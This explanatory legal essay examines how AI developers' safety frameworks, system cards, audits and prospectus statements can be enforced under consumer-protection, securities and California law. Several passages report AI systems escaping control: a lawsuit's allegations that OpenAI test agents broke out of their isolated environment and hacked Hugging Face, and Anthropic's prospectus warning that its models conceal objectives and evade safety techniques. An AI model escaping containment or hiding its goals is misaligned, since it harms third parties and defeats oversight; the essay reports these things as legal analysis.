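# The Legal Effect of AI Developers' Safety Commitments, Certifications and Audits

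## What AI developers publish and how it can reach a court

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies publish which dangerous abilities they test for, what the tests found, what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and who outside the company checks the work. For the most part, no law required them to start. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It described most risk management in the industry as still voluntary, but said a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn parts of it into law.

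A safety commitment is any published statement about what a developer does or will do for safety, whether in a formal policy or a speech. Courts have no general power to enforce these commitments, so anyone who complains that a developer did not act as it said needs a recognised legal ground. Wording that is enough to win on one ground can be useless on another.

### The documents

The central document is the safety framework, in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In that version, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research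 institute. GovAI adds that such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its version the Frontier Safety Framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third edition of Google DeepMind's framework.

Developers revise these texts often, so a claimant has to find the version in force on the day of the conduct. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. The most important change is the February 2026 rewrite. Before it, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it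 will not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Its stated reason is that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, whose second version dates from April 2025.

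Some developers now maintain separate framework documents for their own purposes and for regulators. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the older document as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the new one as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. In the new document, OpenAI designates the text as its official framework under SB 53 and as its public summary for the EU's code of practice. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Separating the documents is sensible, but a promise that appears only in the voluntary one may fall outside a statute that binds the developer to its official one. A regulator could respond by citing OpenAI's statement that the two texts "together describe OpenAI's practices".

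A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its test results and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which come out on a schedule rather than with each release, cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, and include the company's reasoning on whether the benefits justify the risks. A judgement that benefits outweigh risks is much harder to prove false than a test result, which a reader can check against the laboratory's records.

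OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that when OpenAI updated the document in October 2026, the company said its current models do not yet fully reflect it. That public admission makes it hard for anyone to claim that the document misled them about those models.

Usage policies are rules about what customers may not do with a model. Developers also describe how they enforce these rules, and those descriptions are claims about the developers' own conduct. For example, OpenAI (2025) said in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit that its platform safety teams write the policies, monitor usage and take enforcement action. Developers have also made joint pledges to governments, notably at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

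The remaining documents depend on outsiders. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and internal reviews by which an organisation runs its AI work. A certificate under it means that a certifying body has examined the management system, not that it has declared any particular model safe. OpenAI writes that its approach is "informed by" ISO 42001 and that its security programme is "aligned with" ISO 27001, a standard for information security. Neither phrase is a claim to hold a certificate. An audit is an outside examination against stated criteria, which can be narrow. Anthropic promises a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, and specifies that the review will not judge outcomes.

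### Promises, conditions and aspirations

The sentences in a single framework can differ widely in legal strength. In its current policy, Anthropic firmly promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months," and anyone can check the publication dates to see whether it has done so. Most of the firm promises in the policy concern procedure. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees and to record every change to the policy in a public log. A few firm promises concern substance, such as the promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, though Anthropic adds that the specifics may change.

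A conditional promise binds only once its condition is met. Under OpenAI's governance framework, if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented". To rely on this promise, a claimant would have to prove that the risk exceeded the acceptable level, but OpenAI assesses the risk and decides what level is acceptable.

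Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals for improving its safeguards, is an example of an aspiration. The company calls the goals "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Nobody can sue over puffery, the legal term for praise or aspiration too vague for anyone to rely on. But Anthropic also says that it will openly grade its progress towards those goals, so hiding a missed goal would break a promise, even though missing it would not.

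Descriptions of current practice deserve at least as much attention as promises, though readers tend to skim them. OpenAI writes of its frontier models that "Access is tightly managed, environments are continuously monitored". That statement contains no promise about the future and no condition, so whether it was true depends only on OpenAI's practices when it was published.

The if-then commitment is the characteristic clause of a safety framework. It needs a category of danger, a threshold within it, a way of telling whether a model has crossed that threshold, a response, and somebody who decides. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is at the "High" level if, among other things, it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well defended targets. The framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before releasing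 such a model outside the company. A model is at the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

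When a commitment applies only if a model crosses a danger threshold, the crossing is usually the hard part to prove. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that its tests measure proxies for danger and that the final determination is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An outsider trying to show that a model crossed the threshold must therefore dispute a judgement rather than a number. Sometimes the developer removes this difficulty by announcing the crossing itself. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level.

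In the "then" part of the commitment, OpenAI promised to stop development only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it writes the standard for adequacy itself. A dispute would therefore probably be about when OpenAI specified those safeguards and whether development continued before that date. The parties could also dispute when the promise to stop took effect, because OpenAI had said earlier that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI also reports in the governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

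One of Anthropic's conditional promises depends on its competitors' progress. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic says it will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so a claimant trying to enforce it would need evidence of what the company believed about its lead.

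### The vocabulary of a lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July. AI agents that the company was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Most of the terms used in this section come up in the case.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint. Each statement of fact in it is an allegation, which one side asserts and the court has not yet decided is true. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state makes its allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them based on what it has learned but does not claim to know them first-hand. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents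 more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped.

These allegations are not findings of fact, which a judge or jury makes after hearing evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who responded that the suit appears to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI's defence in court may be quite different from this reply to the press.

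The burden of proof determines which side has to convince the court, and how thoroughly. In an American civil case, the party that sues normally has to show that its account is more likely true than not. This standard is much lower than the one in a criminal trial, but if the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins.

If the plaintiff wins, the remedy depends on the claim. Damages compensate someone for a loss. A defendant pays a civil penalty to the state for breaking the law, and the state need not show that anybody lost a particular sum. An injunction orders a defendant to do something or to stop doing it. Bonta asks for civil penalties and an injunction, and Associated Press reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he challenges. He also seeks abatement, which is an order to end a public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community.

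Many cases end in a settlement, usually with no admission by the defendant and no findings of fact by the court. A large settlement is evidence of what the defendant would pay to end the case, but only weak evidence that the defendant broke the law. If a judge enters the agreed terms as an order, however, the defendant can face sanctions for violating them.

### Five routes to legal weight

The table gives the general position in the United States, with SB 53 as the example of a statute. Details vary by state.

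| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that misleads | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, consumers who lost money, investors | A statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choice; private claimants must also show loss, and investors alleging fraud must show intent or recklessness | Injunction, refunds, civil penalties in many government suits, damages for investors |
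| A duty imposed by statute | Under SB 53, only the California Attorney General | That a large frontier developer broke a duty in the act, such as the duty to comply with its own framework | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| Evidence of reasonable care | A person who suffered injury, or the family | That the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard and so caused the harm; the document helps to show what the standard was | Damages |
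| A contract or voluntary undertaking | The other party to the contract; for an undertaking, the person harmed | A binding agreement, a breach and a loss; or that the developer took on a protective task, did it carelessly and so caused harm | Damages, occasionally an order to perform |
| A certificate | Buyers, competitors or a regulator | That the certificate was false or out of date, or covered less than the developer claimed, and that the claim mattered | Injunction against the claim, refunds or damages, civil penalties in some government suits |

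The rows overlap. California's suit belongs mainly in the top one because it rests partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) summarised that part of the case as alleging "unfair" or "fraudulent" conduct. If someone had been physically injured in the same incident, they could have brought a negligence claim and used the same OpenAI documents as evidence.

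A statement's legal strength also varies from row to row of the table. A goal too vague to deceive anyone can still help an injured person, because it may show that the developer knew about the danger. Documents can also help the defendant. A developer that followed its framework exactly will offer that compliance as proof of care, and defendants rely on certificates more often than plaintiffs challenge them.

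Developers correctly call most of these documents voluntary, but the rule against misleading people applies to voluntary statements as much as to compulsory ones. The White House pledges of 2023, for example, contained no enforcement terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* nevertheless warned at the time that a company that broke them could face action by the FTC under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair and deceptive practices.

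A legislature can also attach legal duties to documents that developers first published voluntarily. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its penalty clause covers a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (California Legislature, *Cal. Business and Professions Code*, 2026). The legislature also found that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking "due care" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). That finding gives nobody a right to sue, but lawyers for injured people will very likely quote it.

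The obvious way for a cautious company to protect itself is to promise less. The largest developers in California can no longer do this by publishing nothing, because failing to publish a required framework is itself a violation. They can still word their commitments modestly, as long as the framework contains what the act requires.

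## When a safety statement counts as deceiving consumers or investors

A developer's wording matters most in deception claims, which depend on what readers would reasonably take the words to mean. Consumer law and securities law both forbid misleading statements, but they protect different readers, and an investor alleging fraud must prove much more than a consumer regulator does.

Two invented sentences help to show the difference. Imagine a developer that sells a chatbot by subscription and has both of these on its website:

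- "We run our full set of cyberattack tests on every model before we release it."
- "Safety is at the heart of everything we build."

Imagine too that the developer released its newest model with half of those tests still to run.

### The FTC's three-part test

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices but does not define them. The FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception* does, and courts have broadly followed it. The FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect which products they buy or how they use them.

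To show that a statement is misleading, the FTC does not have to find anyone who believed it, and a company's good faith is no defence. The misleading claim can also be implied. The FTC looks at the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, which can be false even if every sentence is true. For example, Kraft accurately advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that a slice had as much calcium as the milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992.

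The same reasoning applies to a model launch. Suppose a developer announces that it has tested a model rigorously for biological risks, then discloses on page 140 of the system card that it stopped the main test early because it ran out of time. Most subscribers will see only the announcement, so the disclosure probably does not correct their impression that the testing was rigorous.

The second part of the test depends on the audience. If a company aims a statement at a particular group, the FTC judges it from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. Corporate security teams and researchers read system cards, and they know that a test score is only a proxy for danger. A caveat that is adequate for them may be useless to someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with homework. An interpretation can also count as reasonable even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers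 would share it.

A developer's best argument is that its safety statement was not material. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or safety are material, though the company can rebut that presumption. But the 1983 statement was mainly concerned with products that could hurt the buyer. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails may not care how the developer guards its test environments, so the FTC might need a consumer survey to show that an implied claim of this kind is material. However, people do pay more for goods because of how a company makes them, and a developer that advertises its caution will have difficulty arguing that customers ignore it.

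The hypothetical sentence about cyberattack tests would probably be deceptive under the FTC's test. It is an express claim, "every" is unambiguous, and the claim is false for the newest model. The developer would have to argue that subscribers chose its service entirely on price or quality. The sentence about safety being at the heart of everything carries much less legal risk because no particular fact would prove it false. But if the developer used it as the headline above a list of tests it had not finished, the FTC would read the two together.

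An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so the FTC can also win by showing that the company lacked the evidence, without proving that the product fails. In November 2024 the FTC settled with Evolv Technologies, which sold AI-powered security scanners to schools and stadiums, over allegations that Evolv had overstated how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. A developer that announces that its filters block nearly all requests for help with a bioweapon is making the same sort of claim, and it needs test results to support the claim when it publishes.

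A first violation of Section 5 usually costs a company little, because the FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for it, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way of obtaining refunds in federal court. The usual result is a consent order, often lasting 20 years, in which the company promises to stop the practice. Violating the order is much more expensive. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle allegations that it had violated that order.

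### What the privacy cases established

Most American websites of the 1990s did not have to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC began treating the policies as enforceable statements. In 1998 it alleged that GeoCities, a web-hosting company, had told members that it would not share their personal details without permission and had then shared them, and GeoCities settled. Express claims are presumed to be material, and that presumption applied to privacy policies even though few customers read them.

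The case against Eli Lilly is closer to what happens inside an AI laboratory. In 2001 an employee of the drug company emailed 669 subscribers of a reminder service for people taking Prozac, and the message showed every subscriber's address to all the others. The FTC alleged that Lilly's promise of confidentiality implied that it had reasonable procedures to protect the information, and that the company had failed to train or supervise the employee properly. By the same logic, a developer that claims to monitor its test environments continuously also implies that its monitoring system is reasonable. Evidence that nobody read the alerts might prove that claim false, though a single escape by an AI agent would not.

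The FTC can also act before an accident happens. In 2002 it brought a case against Microsoft over security claims for its Passport login service without alleging that anyone had broken in. The FTC has held companies to the technical meaning of their claims, too. In 2020 it alleged that Zoom had advertised "end-to-end" encryption for meetings while keeping keys that could have given it access to their content. A developer that describes a model as "isolated" from the internet, or its weights as "encrypted at rest", should expect the FTC to interpret those terms as an engineer would.

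*Gateway Learning* (2004) is the obvious privacy precedent for a developer that rewrites its framework. Gateway, which sold reading courses, had promised not to rent out customers' data. It later changed the policy and applied the new version to data it had already collected, which the FTC alleged was unfair. The analogy to AI is only partial, because Gateway's customers could not take back the data they had handed over under the old terms, whereas a chatbot subscriber can cancel. A developer can probably weaken a safety commitment for the future if it says so openly. Its position is worse if it used the old text to sell annual subscriptions or left that text on a sales page.

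All five of those cases ended in settlements, so no judge tested the FTC's theories in them. Wyndham, a hotel group, did contest the FTC's claim that its privacy policy had misdescribed its data security. In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss that claim, and Wyndham settled the following year. The theory is therefore well established in practice but has less judicial authority than its long use suggests.

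### California's Unfair Competition Law

A plaintiff suing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) needs only one of its three prongs: unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

A practice is *unlawful* under the UCL if it breaks some other law. A plaintiff can sue under the UCL over that violation, sometimes even when the other law doesn't allow private suits. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on violations of a federal banking statute, although Congress had removed their right to sue under it directly. A subscriber may try the same with SB 53, which only the Attorney General can enforce directly.

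Courts have never agreed on a test for an *unfair* practice in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the company's reasons. Others require a link to a policy the legislature has already declared. A third group borrows the FTC Act's test, which asks whether the practice caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that no benefit outweighed. An unfairness claim can succeed without any false statement, so it suits a complaint that a developer ran dangerous tests carelessly.

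A *fraudulent* practice is one likely to deceive members of the public. It is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud because the plaintiff does not have to show that the company knew the statement was false. This prong applies to the two invented sentences in nearly the same way as the FTC's test.

Who sues matters more than which prong they sue under. The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue without showing that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. They can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

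Private plaintiffs face a harder test because of Proposition 64, which California voters passed in 2004. They must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. If they allege deception, they must also have relied on the statement themselves, though in a class action only the named plaintiffs have to prove this. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court held that people who bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label had lost money, even though the locks worked. A subscriber who chose a chatbot because of the claim about cyberattack tests could use the same argument. Someone on the free tier would struggle to show a loss, since they paid nothing. Private plaintiffs who win under the UCL can get only restitution and an injunction, not damages.

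### When a company joins a public debate

A developer can also argue that its safety statements are political speech. Its executives write essays about AI risk, testify before legislatures and publish frameworks partly to influence regulation. The First Amendment protects mistakes in political debate far more strongly than mistakes in advertising.

Nike tried this argument in *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s critics accused the company of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that the workers received a fair wage and were protected from physical abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the UCL on behalf of the public, alleging that these replies were false.

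In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. The majority considered the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sold shoes, its replies were meant for actual and potential customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. The majority therefore treated these replies as commercial speech, which a state may punish if it is false or misleading. The ruling still left Nike free to argue about globalisation.

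The ruling allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether Nike had lied. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal, then dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Nike would probably have won. Nike settled soon after for $1.5 million, which it paid to a labour-monitoring organisation. *Kasky* is therefore binding in California courts but untested at the national level. Under Proposition 64, Kasky could not bring the case today unless he had lost money.

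If a court applied *Kasky* to a frontier developer, it would probably assess the statements in a single essay separately. A chief executive's argument that Congress should require outside audits is political speech, but a statement in the same essay that the company already lets auditors inspect every model is a factual claim about its own business. The court's treatment of a framework written mainly for regulators and researchers is harder to predict, because the developer could deny that customers were the audience. That denial would be weaker if the sales team sends the framework to corporate buyers.

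### Puffery and aspirations

In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed*, a 1997 appeal about grass seed, the court treated the slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but not the claim that the turf needed 50% less mowing, because a rival could measure the reduction.

Superlatives usually don't count as deception, but there are exceptions. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Anthropic pointed to its testing for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and to its Responsible Scaling Policy after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused it of acting irresponsibly. "Strongest safeguards" on its own looks like puffery because there is no agreed scale of strength, but published tests comparing several developers' models could make it a factual claim. In a 2000 appeal between Pizza Hut and Papa John's, the court held that the slogan "Better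 Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery alone but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing specific sauces and doughs. Papa John's still won because Pizza Hut had not proved that the slogan influenced buyers.

A company's goals are harder to challenge as deceptive than its claims about the present, because a company that sets a target for 2030 has not claimed to have reached it. But goals can still mislead consumers, according to the highest court of the District of Columbia in *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024). Earth Island, an environmental group, alleged that Coca-Cola had presented itself as sustainable, with targets for recyclable packaging and recycled material, while remaining one of the world's largest plastic polluters. A trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirational, but the appeals court revived it.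 The judges reasoned that a company's stated goals can lead reasonable consumers to believe that it is making a serious effort to reach them, and that this belief can be false on the day the company publishes the goals. They also held that the statements did not have to describe a particular product.

The court decided only whether the complaint could proceed, and it was interpreting the District's own consumer statute. That statute lets some non-profit groups sue without having lost money, which makes it attractive to anyone who wants to challenge AI developers but cannot meet the requirements of Proposition 64.

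Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap could plausibly face this kind of argument, even though the company declines to call its goals hard commitments. GovAI reported that Anthropic describes the goals as "ambitious but achievable" and says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. A claimant would have a case if internal messages showed that managers thought a goal was impossible when they published it, or that nobody was working on it. The invented sentence about safety being at the heart of everything could be challenged on the same limited grounds. Even under *Earth Island*, a claimant would need strong evidence of neglect to show that such an empty phrase was false, and missing half the test suite for one model is probably not enough.

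### What investors must prove

Most securities fraud claims use Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, issued in 1942. A private investor must prove:

1. a misleading statement or omission about a material fact
2. scienter, which means intent to deceive or recklessness
3. a connection with buying or selling a security
4. reliance on the statement
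5. an economic loss
6. that the deception caused the loss

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the overall mix of information. Shareholders of a listed company can establish reliance without having read the system card, because under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) courts presume that the market price reflects public statements and that investors rely on the price. The company can try to rebut this presumption. The securities fraud rule also covers private sales of shares, but each buyer in a private sale usually has to prove reliance individually.

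The main obstacle is proving scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness about the truth. Since 1995, private plaintiffs have had to include facts in their complaint that support a "strong inference" of scienter, before they can demand internal documents. In a large laboratory, the person who approves the website may not know that engineers skipped a test. Whistleblowers are therefore very important in these cases, because they can supply internal facts for the complaint.

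The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that the main part of the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A developer that knows an agent escaped its test environment does not break this part of the rule by saying nothing, but it may do so by telling the market that it keeps its agents securely contained.

Buyers of newly issued shares have a separate claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes a company liable for material errors in the registration statement it files before selling shares to the public. These buyers don't have to prove scienter and normally don't have to prove reliance. The table compares what each type of claimant must prove in addition to a misleading, material statement.

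| Claimant | Intent or recklessness | Reliance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, under Section 5 | No | No | No |
| California Attorney General, under the UCL | No | No | No |
| Private plaintiff alleging deception under the UCL | No | Yes | Money or property |
| SEC, under Rule 10b-5 | Yes | No | No |
| Private investor, under Rule 10b-5 | Yes | Yes, often by presumption | Yes, and the deception must have caused it |
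| Private investor, under Section 11 | No | Normally no | A fall in value, but the company can show that something else caused it |

An investor would have to prove more than falsity, even for the invented sentence about cyberattack tests. The false statement must be material, and one incomplete set of tests may not be material to a company with dozens of products. It would be if the untested model brought in a third of revenue, or if customers would cancel on learning the truth. The investor must also show that someone responsible for the sentence knew, or recklessly ignored, that the tests were unfinished, and that the share price fell when the truth came out. A claim based on the sentence about safety being at the heart of everything would almost certainly fail immediately. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded investors by promoting its ethics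 code while its chief executive was breaking it. The court called such a code inherently aspirational.

### Opinions about safety

Developers often state conclusions about safety as beliefs, for example by saying that they consider a model safe enough to release. *Omnicare* (2015) is the leading Supreme Court decision on when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later sued the company over alleged illegal kickbacks.

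The Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. An investor can still win in three ways. The first is to show that the speaker did not hold the opinion. The second is to show that the opinion contains a false fact, as in "we believe the model is safe because it passed all our tests" when it failed one. The third is to show that the company left out facts about how it reached the opinion, so that a reasonable investor would be misled about its basis. Justice Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

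That third possibility matters most for AI. An investor who reads that a developer believes a model is safe would expect the developer to have run the relevant tests and listened to its own specialists. The developer would not necessarily have to disclose a written objection from its safety team, since the Court also said that investors expect some disagreement inside a company. It would be more likely to face liability if the team had never examined the model. The words "we believe" therefore protect a developer mainly when it has tested the model and consulted its specialists.

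### SEC v. SolarWinds

SolarWinds sold Orion, software that organisations used to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers linked to Russia had hidden malicious code in Orion updates and used it to enter customers' systems. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023.

The most important document in the case was a "Security Statement" that SolarWinds posted on its website for customers in 2017. In it, the company said it followed a recognised cybersecurity framework, used a secure development process to build software, monitored its networks, enforced strong passwords and gave employees only the access their jobs required. The SEC alleged that people inside the company knew these claims were untrue. According to the complaint, many employees had administrator rights they did not need, and one password was "solarwinds123".

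In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer, in New York, dismissed most of the case. He held that press releases, blog posts and podcasts about the company's general commitment to security were puffery. He found its warnings to investors about cyberattacks adequate and rejected the SEC's claims about what it disclosed after the attack. But he let the fraud claim based on the Security Statement continue. The SEC had alleged enough facts to show that the passages on access controls and passwords were seriously misleading, and that Brown knew it. The claim could rest on a page written for customers because investors could read it too, and security was central to a company selling this kind of software.

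The court ruled only on whether the SEC's allegations, if true, would amount to fraud, and no court decided whether they were true. The SEC permanently dropped its remaining claims in November 2025 and said that doing so did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. A developer can therefore point out that the SEC obtained nothing after two years. Other judges can still adopt the court's reasoning about the website, though they do not have to, and private shareholders can cite it in their own lawsuits.

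A system card is more like the Security Statement than like the podcasts, because it is a detailed technical description that the developer publishes partly to reassure customers. Safety is also arguably as central to a frontier developer as security was to SolarWinds. The sentence about cyberattack tests is comparable to the passage on passwords, while the sentence about safety being at the heart of everything is comparable to the podcasts.

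### Anthropic's prospectus

A prospectus is the part of a registration statement that a company gives to potential buyers of its shares. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, in a filing called an S-1, and amended it on 2 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that the company sold about 980 million shares at $83, raising $81.3 billion, and that trading began on 19 November. From then on, the audience for Anthropic's safety statements included investors in a large public market.

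Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing. Companies write these sections largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's safety warnings are unusually blunt. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic described its decisions on whether a model is safe enough to release as judgement calls. It did not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

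Anthropic hedged its mission in the same way, writing that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its stated purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the company also warned that people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that it might be unable to buy enough insurance. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reported a further warning that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to incidents and intervention by regulators.

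These warnings make it hard for a shareholder to claim that Anthropic promised a safe product. They protect Anthropic less well against a claim that it described something as a risk when it had already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had told investors that privacy failures might hurt its business when it already knew about a significant one. Anthropic seems to have written parts of its filing with this problem in mind. It warned that hackers could misuse its models, and it also said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 targets. Its warning that someone could inadvertently disable a safeguard would be misleading if that had already happened on a serious scale and Anthropic had not disclosed it.

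The filing could also help consumers, because a warning in a prospectus is good evidence of what the company knew. It does little to correct a claim on a sales page, since subscribers do not read prospectuses. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quoted Anthropic's admission that effects on users' mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". If a developer had made that admission to investors while telling parents that its chatbot was good for children, a regulator would compare the two statements. A claim to have the "strongest safeguards" is easier to reconcile with a warning that there is "no guarantee that safeguards will be adequate", because the best safeguards in an industry can still be too weak.

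A warning also helps a company defend a forecast. A 1995 statute protects forward-looking statements by listed companies from private fraud suits if meaningful warnings accompany them. The statute excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot use it to protect the forecasts in its prospectus. It can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings may prevent a forecast from misleading anyone.

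Section 11 limits shareholders' recovery to the price they paid, capped at the offering price, minus the value of the shares when they sue. Someone who bought Anthropic at its opening price of $111.50 would recover nothing if the shares were worth $90 at that point, because the calculation starts at the $83 offering price. Buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement that contained the error, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. Unless the same registration statement covered those shares, people who bought on the open market may be unable to prove whether they got employees' shares or shares from the offering.

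The most interesting statement for a future claimant appeared outside the prospectus, in a message from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company published the day trading began. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying "unequivocally" that the company will "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as it needs to be confident that they are safe and that humans remain in control. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

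This seems to contradict the warning that models might develop faster than safety measures, because if Anthropic takes as long as it needs, its own models should not develop faster than its safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also read the filing as showing that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic could answer that Amodei promised only to delay an individual unsafe model, which is different from slowing the whole frontier.

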